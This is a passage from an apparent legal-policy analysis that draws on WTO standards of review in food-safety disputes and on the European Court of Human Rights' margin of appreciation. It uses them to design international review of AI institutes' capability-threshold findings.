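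- **Facts:** the panel asks whether the national authority established the facts properly and evaluated them in an unbiased and objective way. If so, the evaluation stands, "even though the panel might have reached a different conclusion".
- **Law:** the panel interprets the treaty by the usual rules. If these allow more than one reading, the authority's measure stands as long as it rests on one of them.

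In paragraphs 114 to 119 of its 1998 report, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to apply this standard to food safety. Negotiators had written it only for anti-dumping cases. Ministers had separately agreed to consider after three years whether it could apply more generally, which suggested they knew it did not yet. The Appellate Body added that a standard of review reflects a balance between the powers states gave the WTO and those they kept, and that judges could upset that balance by importing a standard from elsewhere.

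The Appellate Body turned instead to Article 11, which it read as requiring "neither *de novo* review as such, nor 'total deference'" when a panel examines facts. It said that panels were poorly suited to de novo review, and that a panel that accepted everything a national authority found would not be making an objective assessment. On questions of law, it left panels to apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and gave no extra weight to the state's own reading.

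In a dispute about AI, the rule on law could matter more than the rule on facts. Suppose two institutes read a treaty threshold differently, as the Fudan and Shanghai researchers did with the self-replication red line. If both readings were permissible, a rule like Article 17.6 would let each institute keep its own, so the same model could cross the threshold in one country but not in another. Under the approach in *EC – Hormones*, the review body would choose one reading for everyone. States could combine the two approaches by deferring to institutes on test results but not on the meaning of the threshold.

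Ruling out the extremes still leaves a wide range of possible standards. The legal scholar Guzman (2009), in *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes*, points out that the Appellate Body treated Article 11 inconsistently. In 1998 it read the article as prescribing a standard of review. In a 2001 steel case it saw no conflict between Article 11 and the much more deferential Article 17.6, which implies that Article 11 requires only an absence of bias. In a 2002 case about Chilean farm products it used the article to protect a party's right to respond. Guzman concludes that all three decisions are compatible with reading Article 11 as giving "little or no guidance" on how much to defer. States that adopted the words "objective assessment" for AI would leave that choice to the members of the review body.

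### The four steps

The EC kept its ban after losing, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs worth $116.8 million. The EC commissioned 17 studies of the hormones, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures reviewed them, with other evidence, in opinions of 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol-17β, was a "complete carcinogen", able to start tumours and promote their growth. It could not estimate the size of the risk or identify a safe level of exposure.

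In 2003 the EC made the ban on meat treated with oestradiol-17β permanent and the ban on the other five hormones provisional. It said it had now complied with the 1998 ruling, and in November 2004 it brought a case against the United States and Canada for keeping their sanctions in place. To decide that case, *US/Canada – Continued Suspension*, the panel had to examine the EC's new risk assessment. The panel found the assessment inadequate in March 2008, but in October the Appellate Body reversed that finding and explained how a panel should review a risk assessment.

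The test is in paragraphs 590 to 592 of the official report; some online copies number the paragraphs differently. The state's task is to assess the risk, and the panel's is to review the assessment. The panel does not decide whether the assessment is correct. It asks whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it, and does so in four steps:

1. **Identify the scientific basis of the measure.** The panel starts with the evidence on which the state relied, not with its own survey of the field.
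2. **Check that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source.** A minority view is acceptable, and other scientists need not agree that it is right. But the work must be rigorous enough for the relevant scientific community to regard it as legitimate science.
3. **Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent.** The particular conclusions that the state drew must find sufficient support in the evidence it used.
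4. **Check that the results "sufficiently warrant" the measure.** This is the rational relationship from 1998, and here too the state may rely on a minority view.

The Appellate Body limited panels' use of outside experts accordingly. A panel may ask scientists to help with any of the four steps, including judging whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion, but it may not ask whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result. An expert may therefore have to tell the panel that an argument is respectable even if they think it is wrong.

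Paragraph 601 applies the steps to an argument made up of several claims. The EC claimed that oestradiol-17β was genotoxic, meaning that it damages genetic material, and that nobody could therefore set a safe level. According to the Appellate Body, the panel should first have examined the evidence, its source and the reasoning for the genotoxicity claim, and then made a similar inquiry into the claim about safe levels. A reviewer of a capability finding could also examine each claim in turn, because good evidence that a model scored poorly does not automatically support the further claim that it could not help an attacker.

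### How the panel came to act as a risk assessor

The panel had stated the law more or less correctly. It cited Article 11, accepted that a state may rely on minority views and said that it was not carrying out its own risk assessment. But it then made mistakes in its method.

The panel had consulted six scientists individually, and much of its reasoning summarised their answers. Where they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the view it found most specific and best supported. It turned to issues in the EC's 1999 opinion only after summarising the answers. In paragraph 598, the Appellate Body said that the panel should have started with the EC's assessment and used the experts to test it. By choosing among the experts, the panel had decided which science was best, which was not its role.

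Genotoxicity was the clearest example. The EC's committee had cited several studies, but the panel did not mention them in its analysis and instead discussed whether scientists generally accepted that the hormone was genotoxic in living animals. One expert, Dr Boobis, said there was no good evidence of this. Another, Dr Guttenplan, pointed to a study that reported mutations in the skin of mice and said the evidence was now much stronger. A third, Dr Cogliano, thought neither side had demonstrated its position on a safe level and that each was interpreting the evidence through its own assumptions. The panel quoted testimony that seemed to help the EC but did not explain why that testimony left its conclusion unchanged.

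The panel also reported that three experts saw no appreciable risk of cancer from the residues. The Appellate Body objected to the panel asking the experts this question, because neither the panel nor the experts were responsible for deciding how large the risk was.

The panel also erred by setting aside evidence about misuse. The experts had assumed in their conclusions about risk that farmers followed good veterinary practice. The EC's committee had looked at what happened when they did not, and reported that misplaced implants and wrong doses could leave between twice and several hundred times as much hormone in the meat. The Appellate Body had already said in 1998 that a risk assessment may cover "the real world where people live and work and die". An AI institute would make a comparable error if it tested a model with its safeguards on, assumed that users would not bypass them, and drew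 a conclusion about determined attackers.

The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the EC had to assess the specific risk from residues in treated meat, though the EC only had to show that the residues were one of several factors contributing to possible harm. But it found that the panel had misallocated the burden of proof and relied on two experts whose selection was unfair to the EC.

The ruling did not establish that the EC's science was sound, and it made no finding on whether the permanent ban complied with the SPS Agreement. In paragraph 620 the Appellate Body said that the panel's analysis had too many flaws, and the facts were too contested, for it to decide the question itself. After more than three years of litigation, the judges had settled how to review the assessment but not whether it passed. A review body for AI would need the power to order a fresh review, or to complete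 one itself, because a developer could train and release a new model long before a second case ended.

### The same questions for an AI institute

The Appellate Body wrote its test for food, so any version for AI is an adaptation. The steps themselves translate easily:

| WTO step | Question for the institute | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific basis | Which tests, logs and arguments did you rely on? | The institute cannot say which test runs support its conclusion. |
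| Respected and qualified source | Would competent evaluators accept your methods as rigorous, even if they would have chosen others? | The testers used a scoring rule that they knew missed many successes. |
| Objective and coherent reasoning | Does each conclusion follow from the evidence, including the evidence against it? | The institute tested only chat answers but drew a conclusion about a model with laboratory software. |
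| Results sufficiently warrant the measure | Does the finding justify the halt, or the decision not to order one? | A model gave slight help on one task, and the government halted all work on it. |

The question about reasoning probably transfers best to AI, because a reviewer can compare an institute's conclusion with its scores without access to the model, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The other questions raise difficulties that were absent or mild in the hormone cases.

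The scientific basis for the EC's ban was fairly easy to identify because the EC's committee had published its opinions and scientists elsewhere could study the same hormones. An institute's evidence may consist of secret tests on an unreleased model that nobody else can use. A reviewer could still ask what the institute relied on, but might have no independent research to compare with the answer.

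The question about sources assumes a scientific community with its own standards. Toxicologists have long-established methods for studying whether a chemical causes cancer. AI evaluators have had much less time to agree on theirs, and the international network's July guidance does not cover some of the tests that matter most. Without an accepted standard, a reviewer who asks whether a method is "respectable" may end up relying on the reputation of the institute that used it, which would come close to total deference.

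The rule on minority views creates a more serious problem, because its effect depends on which way the finding goes. In the hormone cases it protected a government that wanted to be more cautious than most scientists thought necessary, and it would likewise protect an institute that based a positive finding on a credible minority opinion. But it would also protect an institute that based a negative finding on a minority opinion that the model was safe, even if most experts thought it dangerous. The Appellate Body's reasons do not support that result. It allowed for minority views partly because responsible governments act prudently when harm could be irreversible or deadly. An agreement based on this reasoning would let an institute rely on a minority view to restrict a model, but would require it to answer credible minority evidence of danger before clearing one.

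Weak elicitation is also hard to catch with this test. A reviewer can ask whether the testers' effort met the standards of their field. But under the limits in paragraph 592, the reviewer could not ask outside experts whether they would have used better tools and found more. A false negative could therefore pass all four steps. WTO panels can tolerate some such errors because the test is meant to leave scientific judgement with the state, but states that would share the harm from a missed capability have less reason to accept these errors.

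The last step, checking whether the results justify the measure, may add little to a review under an AI agreement. Under the SPS Agreement, a state assesses a risk and then chooses a response, such as a ban, a residue limit or a label, so a panel can compare the response with the assessment. If an AI agreement made a halt automatic when a model crossed the threshold, the states would already have chosen the response. The step would matter if the agreement let governments choose between responses, such as a halt or tighter security.

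Each WTO member decides how much risk is acceptable in its own territory. The Appellate Body held that this choice may affect the scope and methods of the member's risk assessment, but not its rigour or result. Parties to an AI agreement would instead have set the acceptable level together when they defined the threshold, so an institute could not defend a lenient finding by saying that its government tolerates more risk than others do.

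These differences partly reflect the purpose of the SPS Agreement. Hoekman and Trachtman (2010), in *Continued suspense*, argue that the agreement requires a scientific basis mainly to help reveal what a government intended. If there is some real science behind a ban, the government was probably trying to protect health rather than its farmers. On this view a fairly undemanding test is enough, because a pretext will usually lack even modest support. Such a test could also help expose a government that used a positive finding on AI to hold back a foreign competitor. It would be less useful against an honest mistake in a negative finding, where the institute had respectable evidence but did not look hard enough.

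### How much room the words leave a reviewer

The obvious criticism of the four-step test is that reviewers can interpret "coherent" and "respectable" however they like. Dr Guttenplan told the panel that the EC had done "a thorough job" of identifying how oestradiol-17β in meat might harm people. He also said that the evidence on whether such harm occurred was weak, though the potential for it seemed reasonable. Two reviewers could both claim to apply paragraph 591 to this evidence and still disagree. A strict reviewer could conclude that weak evidence does not warrant a permanent ban, while a lenient one could answer that the EC had to show only a potential for harm and that a qualified scientist had found one.

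The choice between them has political consequences. Peel (2012) notes in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* that the standard of review is critical in determining how much authority WTO members keep to regulate risk. A review body with the same freedom to choose could be strict with one country's institute and lenient with another's without departing from the text. Hoekman and Trachtman expect the uncertainty to favour governments, and they consider the requirement to justify measures scientifically "in practice rather weak" as a constraint.

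One reply is that no wording could do much better. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008), a commentary written soon after the ruling, compares it to a 1951 US Supreme Court decision on how judges should review the factual findings of government agencies. Justice Frankfurter wrote there that a court must respect a certain mood "as a standard for judgment and not as a body of rigid rules". On this reading, the Appellate Body told panels to be more deferential and trusted them to work out what that meant in each case. The commentary acknowledges that WTO review differs in context from review within one country. This matters because judges in one legal system share training and precedents that help them recognise a mood, and members of a new international body for AI would lack these at first. But the more explicit wording of the Anti-Dumping Agreement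 does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether an evaluation was "proper" or "unbiased".

A better reply is that the test constrains how a reviewer works, even if it often leaves the result open. The Appellate Body could show that the panel had started in the wrong place, left out the studies the EC relied on, failed to deal with testimony that contradicted its conclusion and considered a question outside its task. Someone who disagreed with the Appellate Body about oestradiol-17β could still check each of these errors. The criticism is therefore right about close cases like Dr Guttenplan's evidence, but it goes too far if it implies that the test permits anything.

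Another way to limit a reviewer's freedom is to exclude some questions from review. Schropp (2012), writing about a later dispute over apples, argues that certain decisions in a risk assessment "cannot be subject to external review" because they involve subjective trade-offs. For a capability finding, these might include the choice of a confidence level, if the states had left that to the institute. The review body would accept the chosen level and check only that the institute had applied it consistently. It could still decide whether the scores supported the conclusion, where the word "coherent" has a fairly clear meaning. For instance, an institute that saw no successes in ten trials could not coherently claim to have shown that the success rate was below 5%.

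## How WTO panels applied the test and what followed

The four-step test of 2008 formally leaves scientific judgement with the state, but states that had to defend a risk assessment at the WTO have nearly always lost. *Australia – Apples*, which the Appellate Body decided in November 2010, shows in unusual detail how a panel found fault with a long numerical assessment.

### How Australia assessed the risk from apples

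Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921 to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees. In 1999, after three refusals, New Zealand asked for access again, and Australian officials began an import risk analysis that took more than seven years. The final version, in 2006, allowed imports under conditions that Schropp describes as so strict and expensive that the ban in effect continued. New Zealand challenged 17 of the conditions at the WTO.

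The appeal report, the WTO's *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010), describes the method. For fire blight, the officials:

1. estimated that 3.9% of the imported apples would carry the bacterium;
2. estimated how likely such an apple was to end up near a susceptible plant and infect it, and how likely the disease was then to take hold and spread;
3. combined these estimates in a computer simulation, with expected imports of about 150 million apples a year;
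4. turned the resulting probability into a verbal label and combined it, in a matrix, with a label for the consequences, which they rated "high".

According to Schropp, the simulation gave a median probability of 0.044 a year, or about one outbreak every 23 years. That counted as "very low" on the officials' scale, and under the matrix a very low probability with high consequences was a "low" risk. Australia's policy was to accept nothing above a "very low" risk, so it imposed conditions.

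| Annual probability of an outbreak | Label | Risk if consequences are "high" | Conditions needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 | Very low | Low | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Extremely low | Very low | No |
| 0 to 1 in 1 million | Negligible | Negligible | No |

### How one assumed range drove the result

The officials put the chance of an infected apple passing the disease to a nearby plant in their lowest range, zero to one in a million. They labelled this range "negligible" and defined it as covering events that "would almost certainly not occur". Their simulation used a uniform distribution, which treated every value in the range as equally likely, so the average was one in two million.

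That sounds tiny, but Australia expected a lot of apples:

- Infected apples per year: 150 million × 0.039 = 5.85 million
- Transfers of the disease per year: 5.85 million × 0.0000005 ≈ 2.9

The officials' numbers imply about three occurrences a year of an event that would "almost certainly not occur". The figure of 2.9 is not a forecast of outbreaks, because it does not account for the likelihood that most apples would end up far from a susceptible plant or the possibility that most infections would not spread.

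If the top of the range had been one in 100 million, the transfers would have fallen to 0.029 a year. If nothing else changed, the probability of an outbreak would also have fallen about a hundredfold, from 0.044 to 0.00044. The label would have become "extremely low" and the risk "very low", so Australia would have needed no conditions. New Zealand made this argument on appeal, with slightly different rounding that gave one outbreak in 2,220 years instead of one in 22. Any ceiling below about one in 44 million would have removed the need for conditions.

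The shape of the distribution mattered less. One of the panel's experts, Dr Sgrillo, preferred a triangular distribution, which lets the assessor treat some values as more likely than others. Even if the officials had used one that made zero the most likely value, the average would have fallen by only a third, the probability of an outbreak would have fallen to about 0.029, and the label would have stayed the same.

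The panel found that the officials had not justified the range and that it exaggerated the risk. New Zealand's foreign ministry argued in its *Appellee Submission of New Zealand* (MFAT, 2010) that the officials had taken their ranges from general draft guidelines of 2001 without asking whether these suited a product traded in such numbers. The Appellate Body agreed that the choice of range could distort the final rating, and held that this flaw alone put Australia in breach.

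The same label could also cover large differences. For a second pest, the apple leafcurling midge, the officials used two sets of data. One implied that 4.1% of imported apples would be infested and the other 0.13%, a thirtyfold difference, yet the risk rating under the matrix was "low" both times.

In a capability finding, the same mistake could hide a danger. Suppose an institute calls any success rate below 0.1% "negligible", and a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 0.05%. If attackers make 10,000 independent attempts, about five would be expected to succeed. A reviewer who sees "negligible" should ask what rate it refers to and how many attempts the institute assumed.

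### Why the panel rejected the expert judgements

The Australian officials used their own expert judgement where they thought the evidence was limited or the biology naturally variable, and the panel accepted that they could. But it objected that they had discussed the science at length and then produced numbers with little explanation of how they got from one to the other. They had also relied on judgement at several points where evidence was available, without saying why. The officials had made an estimate for each of eight steps in the apples' journey from the orchard to Australia, and the panel found that the evidence they cited did not adequately support four of the estimates.

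New Zealand also argued that the team worked by consensus, described no recognised method for combining experts' opinions and included a prominent member of Australia's apple industry. A government that doubted a capability finding would probably make similar arguments about an institute that employed people from the developer under test.

On appeal, Australia argued for a much lighter check. It said the panel should have asked only whether each intermediate judgement fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate, and should have tested only the final conclusion for coherence. The Appellate Body disagreed. It said the legitimacy test applied to the science that a state relies on, such as published studies. It treated the officials' inferences from those studies and their expert judgement as reasoning, so the panel could ask whether the evidence supported them.

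The structure of the analysis also worked against Australia. The analysis calculated the overall result from intermediate estimates and gave no separate argument for it, so the panel would have had almost nothing to review if it could not examine those estimates. The panel also did not have to show that each fault was enough to invalidate the analysis on its own, since the faults could be serious enough together.

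For an AI institute, this means it would have to record what evidence its experts saw and how that evidence led them to judge the model well below the threshold, not just report their judgment.

Schropp thinks the Appellate Body gave panels too little guidance on how to review such judgements. Some of Australia's estimates concerned questions that probably no one had studied, such as how close particular kinds of apple handlers were to particular kinds of plants. Requiring an assessor to explain such a guess may add detail without making it any better supported. This is a fair objection to demanding a derivation for every number, but it does not excuse the officials for using judgement where they had evidence.

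Two of the panel's experts, Dr Deckers and Dr Paulin, rated the possible consequences of fire blight as "high", as Australia had, although both qualified this. The panel still found Australia's assessment of the consequences unsupported. The Appellate Body saw no contradiction, because the panel was reviewing the reasons for the rating and not deciding whether the rating was right. It did say that the panel should have explained this more clearly. Under the same approach, a review body could reject a correct positive finding, so the agreement would need to say whether the halt continued while the institute corrected its reasoning.

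### A protection level with a number and words

*Korea – Radionuclides* arose from the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Korea required extra tests on Japanese food and banned some fish, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. According to the WTO's summary, *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019), one of Japan's main claims was that Korea's measures restricted trade more than they needed to, but Japan did not claim that Korea lacked a proper risk assessment.

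That claim comes under Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement, where a panel has to decide for itself whether the complaining state's alternative would achieve the protection the other state has chosen. Lewis (2011) points out in *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* that the Appellate Body in *Australia – Apples* had called the panel's fear of slipping into de novo review "misplaced" under Article 5.6. So the level of deference in WTO law varies even within one agreement.

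Japan's alternative was to test food for radioactive caesium and admit it if the level was below 100 becquerels per kilogram. According to the Asan Institute, a Korean think tank, Japan argued that Korea's extra tests took six weeks and added about 50% to the cost of exporting. The panel agreed that Japan's proposal was significantly less restrictive. It then had to compare the proposal with Korea's chosen level of protection, which had three parts:

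- radioactivity in food should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment;
- it should be as low as reasonably achievable;
- consumers' exposure should stay below 1 millisievert a year.

The panel concluded that caesium testing would keep exposure below 1 millisievert and would therefore be enough. In April 2019 the Appellate Body reversed this. The panel had accepted that Korea's level of protection had three parts, but in effect it had tested Japan's alternative only against the dose limit. Food can meet a dose limit and still be more radioactive than food from an ordinary environment. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the alternative met all three parts, and Korea kept its measures.

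States could easily write a capability threshold of this kind. They might agree that a model is below the threshold only if it completes fewer than 20% of a set of biology tasks and gives a non-expert no meaningful help with a weapon. An institute that reported a score of 12% without assessing the second condition would repeat the panel's mistake, and so would a reviewer who accepted its finding.

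The drafters would have to say how the two parts combine. In this example a model must pass both to be cleared, as Japanese food had to meet all of Korea's aims. If the agreement instead said that a model *crosses* the threshold only when it scores above 20% and gives meaningful help, the same two tests would make a halt much harder to trigger. If the drafters want the score to define "meaningful help", they should say so, because a reviewer who follows *Korea – Radionuclides* will otherwise give those words a meaning separate from the score.

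The Appellate Body did not fully settle how a panel should test a qualitative aim, however. A phrase like "as low as reasonably achievable" sets no obvious limit, so a government could use it to reject almost any alternative. This matters less if the states have agreed on the aim together, because the review body can then give it one meaning for all of them.

### How much panels defer in practice

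*The Changing Faces of Deference under the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that panels review risk assessments more closely than the Appellate Body's words suggest, sometimes in a way that resembles de novo review, which "invariably leads to findings of violation". The main disputes up to 2010 largely fit that description. The comments on the first five draw on Schropp, who sees the WTO as alternating between deference and intrusion.

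| Dispute | How the WTO reviewed the science | Result for the restricting state |
|---|---|---|
| *EC – Hormones* (1998) | With considerable deference in principle | Lost |
| *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999) | More strictly, requiring a "rational or objective relationship" to the evidence | Lost |
| *Japan – Apples* (2003) | Close to de novo | Lost |
| *EC – Biotech* (2006) | The panel chose between competing experts | Lost |
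| *US/Canada – Continued Suspension* (2008) | The Appellate Body told the panel to defer more | No ruling on the ban |
| *Australia – Apples* (2010) | With close attention to the reasoning | Lost |

Five defeats in six is a high rate, though "invariably" slightly overstates it. The table also omits later SPS rulings, such as India's 2015 loss over its restrictions against bird flu.

Even a deferential panel would have ruled against some of these states, so their defeats do not prove that panels fail to defer. Governments choose which cases to bring, and they tend to bring strong ones. According to Lewis, many observers expected New Zealand to win easily because the WTO had already found no scientific evidence that mature, symptomless apples spread fire blight. She also says that many Australian officials privately admitted that the ban was unjustified.

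Lewis reads *Australia – Apples* as showing that the Appellate Body defers more to a state's scientific sources than to its reasoning. This reading fits the cases better than a general claim that panels ignore the standard. Such review is demanding for the state, since most of an assessor's work is reasoning. When WTO members adopted the ruling, Australia complained of a "significant element of uncertainty" about the standard of review, according to a summary by the University of Reading (2010).

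The 2025 article contrasts these cases with disputes under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers product rules such as packaging and labelling. TBT panels adopted the same standard of review, but the defending governments won on essential issues in two recent disputes, over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco and the EU's rules on biofuels.

The agreements' different requirements may be part of the explanation. Under the SPS Agreement a state must have a risk assessment that supports its measure, so a gap in the reasoning can itself be a breach. The TBT Agreement has no equivalent rule, and the complaining state usually has to show that the measure restricts trade more than necessary, so a gap in the evidence often hurts the complainant. If that is right, the drafters of an AI agreement could change the outcome of reviews without changing the standard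 of review. For example, they could require an institute to justify its finding, and it would then lose more often than if its critics had to prove the finding wrong.

### What the rulings achieved

The EC kept its hormone ban past the May 1999 deadline for complying with the first ruling. In July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate by up to $116.8 million a year and Canada by up to C$11.3 million. The United States then put 100% tariffs on a list of European foods. The authorised amounts were small relative to the EC's economy, and the EC kept the ban in place after the retaliation began.

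In May 2009, after thirteen years of litigation and sanctions, the EC and the United States reached a deal. The second hormone case had ended six months earlier without a decision on the ban. The EC agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef free of duty, with a larger quota to follow, provided the cattle had not received growth hormones. The United States therefore gained better access for hormone-free beef, but not for the hormone-treated beef in dispute. It ended its remaining tariffs in 2011, and in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve up to 35,000 tonnes of the quota for American farmers.

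Such a bargain works when the harm is lost sales, because a state can make up for them with other sales. It would not work if a state wrongly found that a dangerous AI model was below a capability threshold, because trade concessions such as a beef quota cannot compensate a country for an attack that used the model. WTO remedies also do not normally cover harm that has already happened.

Australia changed its rules after the appeal. Schropp notes that in less than six months its officials produced a new draft analysis, which found the risk from all three pests acceptable as long as New Zealand growers followed their standard commercial practices. The first shipments arrived in August 2011, although New Zealand still thought the remaining requirements excessive and some Australian states threatened to refuse the fruit. Lewis thinks the government needed an outside ruling to overcome pressure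 from Australian apple growers. A review body could similarly help a government that privately doubts its institute's finding but does not want to confront a powerful developer.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body can no longer correct panels. It needs three members to hear an appeal, and from 2017 the United States blocked new appointments. By December 2019 only one member was left, whose term ended in November 2020, and the seats are still empty in 2026.

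The United States complained, among other things, that the Appellate Body had disregarded the more deferential standard of review in the Anti-Dumping Agreement. A court may lose a powerful member's support if it defers less than that member thinks it promised to.

A state that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which lawyers call appealing "into the void" because nobody can hear it. The WTO cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, so the report never becomes binding.

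In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Australia and other members set up a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which three arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. The arrangement is voluntary and the United States has not joined, so it does not cover disputes involving that country. An AI agreement with a similar gap would leave out the country where many of the leading developers are based.

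### Years of litigation and weeks between models

The WTO set up the *Australia – Apples* panel in January 2008 and adopted the ruling in December 2010, almost 35 months later. The same process took about 43 months in *Korea – Radionuclides*. The restrictions stayed in force throughout both cases.

The panel stage took up most of that time. In *Australia – Apples*, the panel took about 31 months and the appeal took 90 days. In September 2008 the panel's chairman said that it would miss the usual six-month limit, partly because it was consulting scientists. The panel then expected to finish by July 2009, according to USTR, the US trade office, but it took a year longer.

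Anthropic, by comparison, assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April, eight or nine weeks apart. At about one model every two months, a single developer could release 17 models in the time the apple dispute took, and at least one during the 90-day appeal. A review at the WTO's pace could still settle what a threshold means for later models, but it would come far too late to decide whether to halt the model that started the dispute.

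## The margin of appreciation at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Most of its cases come from individuals, who must first take their complaint through their own country's courts. By the time a case reaches the Court, national judges and often a parliament have already considered the issue, and the Court has to decide how wide a margin of appreciation to leave the state.

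Many of these cases depend more on values than on science. But the Court has also ruled on aircraft noise, vaccines and climate change, and it has explained at length why it leaves some questions to the state. Someone designing a review body for AI needs to examine those explanations closely, because a good reason to defer to a country on morals may not justify deferring to it on what a model can do.

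### Why the Court deferred over a schoolbook

In 1971 English police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for readers aged 12 to 18 that included a section on sex. The courts convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws. He complained under the European Convention on Human Rights that the seizure and conviction violated his freedom of expression. The Convention allows a state to restrict that freedom when "necessary in a democratic society" to protect morals.

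The British government wanted the Court to ask only whether the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin of appreciation. Most members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the Court did, agreed. A minority wanted the Court to examine the book itself and decide afresh.

In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights took a middle course, as the WTO's Appellate Body would 22 years later. It left the English courts some discretion because European countries had no common view of morals and opinions were changing fast. It thought state authorities could usually judge what morals required, and whether a restriction was necessary, better than an international court could, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries".

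But the Court kept the final say. It said the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", which covers both the law and the decisions that apply it, even those of independent national courts. The judges would ask whether the state's reasons were "relevant and sufficient". They would also look at the book and Handyside's evidence, because supervision would be illusory if they read only the national judgment.

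The Court ruled against Handyside. He had pointed out that translations of the book circulated freely in most of the Convention's member states, but the Court replied that each state could take its own approach in light of domestic conditions.

### What makes the margin wider or narrower

The Court has never given states a fixed margin. Its width depends on several factors, and these are the most relevant to a review of capability findings:

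| Factor | Points to a wider margin | Points to a narrower margin |
|---|---|---|
| The right at stake | The case concerns general economic or social policy. | The state interferes with an intimate part of private life, as Northern Ireland did by criminalising gay sex. |
| European consensus | States disagree, as they did about morals in 1976. | States largely agree, as they do that climate change is a grave threat. |
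| Technical complexity | The state had to choose between several defensible ways of handling a complex problem. | The problem is complex, but the dispute is about whether the state must act at all. |
| Quality of the national process | Parliament and the courts weighed the competing interests carefully. | The authorities gave thin reasons or ignored an important interest. |

The factors often conflict, and the Court has no formula for weighing them. In a case about night flights at Heathrow, the British government argued for a wide margin because the flights were a matter of general policy, while residents argued for a narrow one because sleep is an intimate part of life. The Court said it could settle the question only by looking at the context of the case.

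### Who decides, and how much states may differ

In 2006 the legal scholar George Letsas argued that the phrase "margin of appreciation" covers two separate ideas. Adapted slightly for the purposes of review, they are:

- **The structural margin** concerns who is better placed to decide. The Court accepts a national judgement, at least partly, because the national authority has better knowledge or more legitimacy than an international court.
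- **The substantive margin** concerns how much variation the rule itself allows. Two states can adopt different policies, and both comply.

*Handyside* involved both structural and substantive reasons for deference. The structural reason was that the Court thought English judges knew more about English conditions. The substantive reason was that the Court accepted that Denmark could permit the book and England could ban it without either country breaking the Convention.

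Only the structural margin can be deference about facts. A reviewer can tell the two kinds of margin apart by asking whether two states with the same evidence could reach opposite results and both be right. Two states could do so when judging a schoolbook. But if two institutes test the same version of a model against the same threshold and disagree about whether it crossed, at least one is wrong. A review body might still accept the answer of an institute that had better access to the model, but it could not treat that answer as a matter of national choice.

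The Court seldom says which idea it is using. In *Subsidiarity does not win cases*, Molbæk-Steensig coded how different actors used the term "margin of appreciation" in 202 of the Court's more important cases from February 2012 to the end of 2019. Only about 11% of the Court's own mentions were arguments that national authorities were better placed, and about another 9% concerned respect for national courts, parliaments or procedures. Most of the rest explained the doctrine in standard wording, defined the scope of a right or weighed competing interests. Anyone citing a Strasbourg judgment to support deferring to an AI institute should therefore first check that the judgment was about deference to somebody's knowledge.

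### Night flights and a fact the Court left open

In 1993 the British government introduced a quota system for night flights at Heathrow that let airlines fly a few noisy aircraft or a larger number of quieter ones. Residents complained that the flights kept them awake and violated their right to respect for private life and the home.

The government relied on a 1992 study of sleep near four airports, which found that aircraft noise below 80 decibels outdoors was very unlikely to disturb anyone more than usual, and that between 80 and 95 decibels an average person had about a 1 in 75 chance of waking. The most sensitive 2–3% might be twice as likely to wake. The residents replied that the World Health Organization's guideline was 60 decibels and that almost all of them had experienced more than 80. They also said that the government had studied only how often noise disturbed people's sleep,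 not how often it kept them from falling asleep.

A chamber of the Court agreed with the residents in 2001, partly because the government had not properly studied the flights' effect on sleep or their economic value. In July 2003, in *Hatton v United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, reversed that ruling by twelve votes to five. It said governments must carry out appropriate studies but do not need "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect of a problem before they decide. It credited the government with monitoring the noise, consulting the public and limiting each scheme to five years so that new research could inform the next one.

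The Grand Chamber did not accept the government's account of the noise, though. The two sides disagreed about whether nights had become louder under the new scheme, and the judges said they could make no firm finding. They could leave this open because they were deciding whether the policy struck a fair balance between residents and the economy, and they thought it did. A body reviewing a capability finding usually could not leave the facts open, because the whole dispute is whether the model crossed the threshold. If the reviewers cannot tell, the side with the burden of proof will lose.

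It also mattered to the judges that people who were unusually sensitive to noise could move away without losing money, because house prices had held up. Moving would not protect people in other countries from a model that helps someone make a weapon.

The residents won on a separate claim, that Britain had not given them the effective domestic remedy the Convention requires. British judges at the time could ask only whether the scheme was unlawful, irrational or patently unreasonable, not whether the claimed increase in night flights was a justified limit on the residents' rights. By sixteen votes to one, the Grand Chamber held that this was not enough. It was willing to defer to the government, but it expected a national court to be able to examine the decision more closely. An AI agreement could similarly make deference depend on a domestic review by people outside the testing team who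 have the power to question the finding itself.

### Vaccines and borrowed scientific agreement

In *Vavřička and Others v Czech Republic* (2021), the Grand Chamber considered a law that required parents to vaccinate their children against nine diseases. The authorities had fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for refusing to vaccinate his two children, and nursery schools had turned away children from other families. By sixteen votes to one, the Court found no violation of the right to respect for private life.

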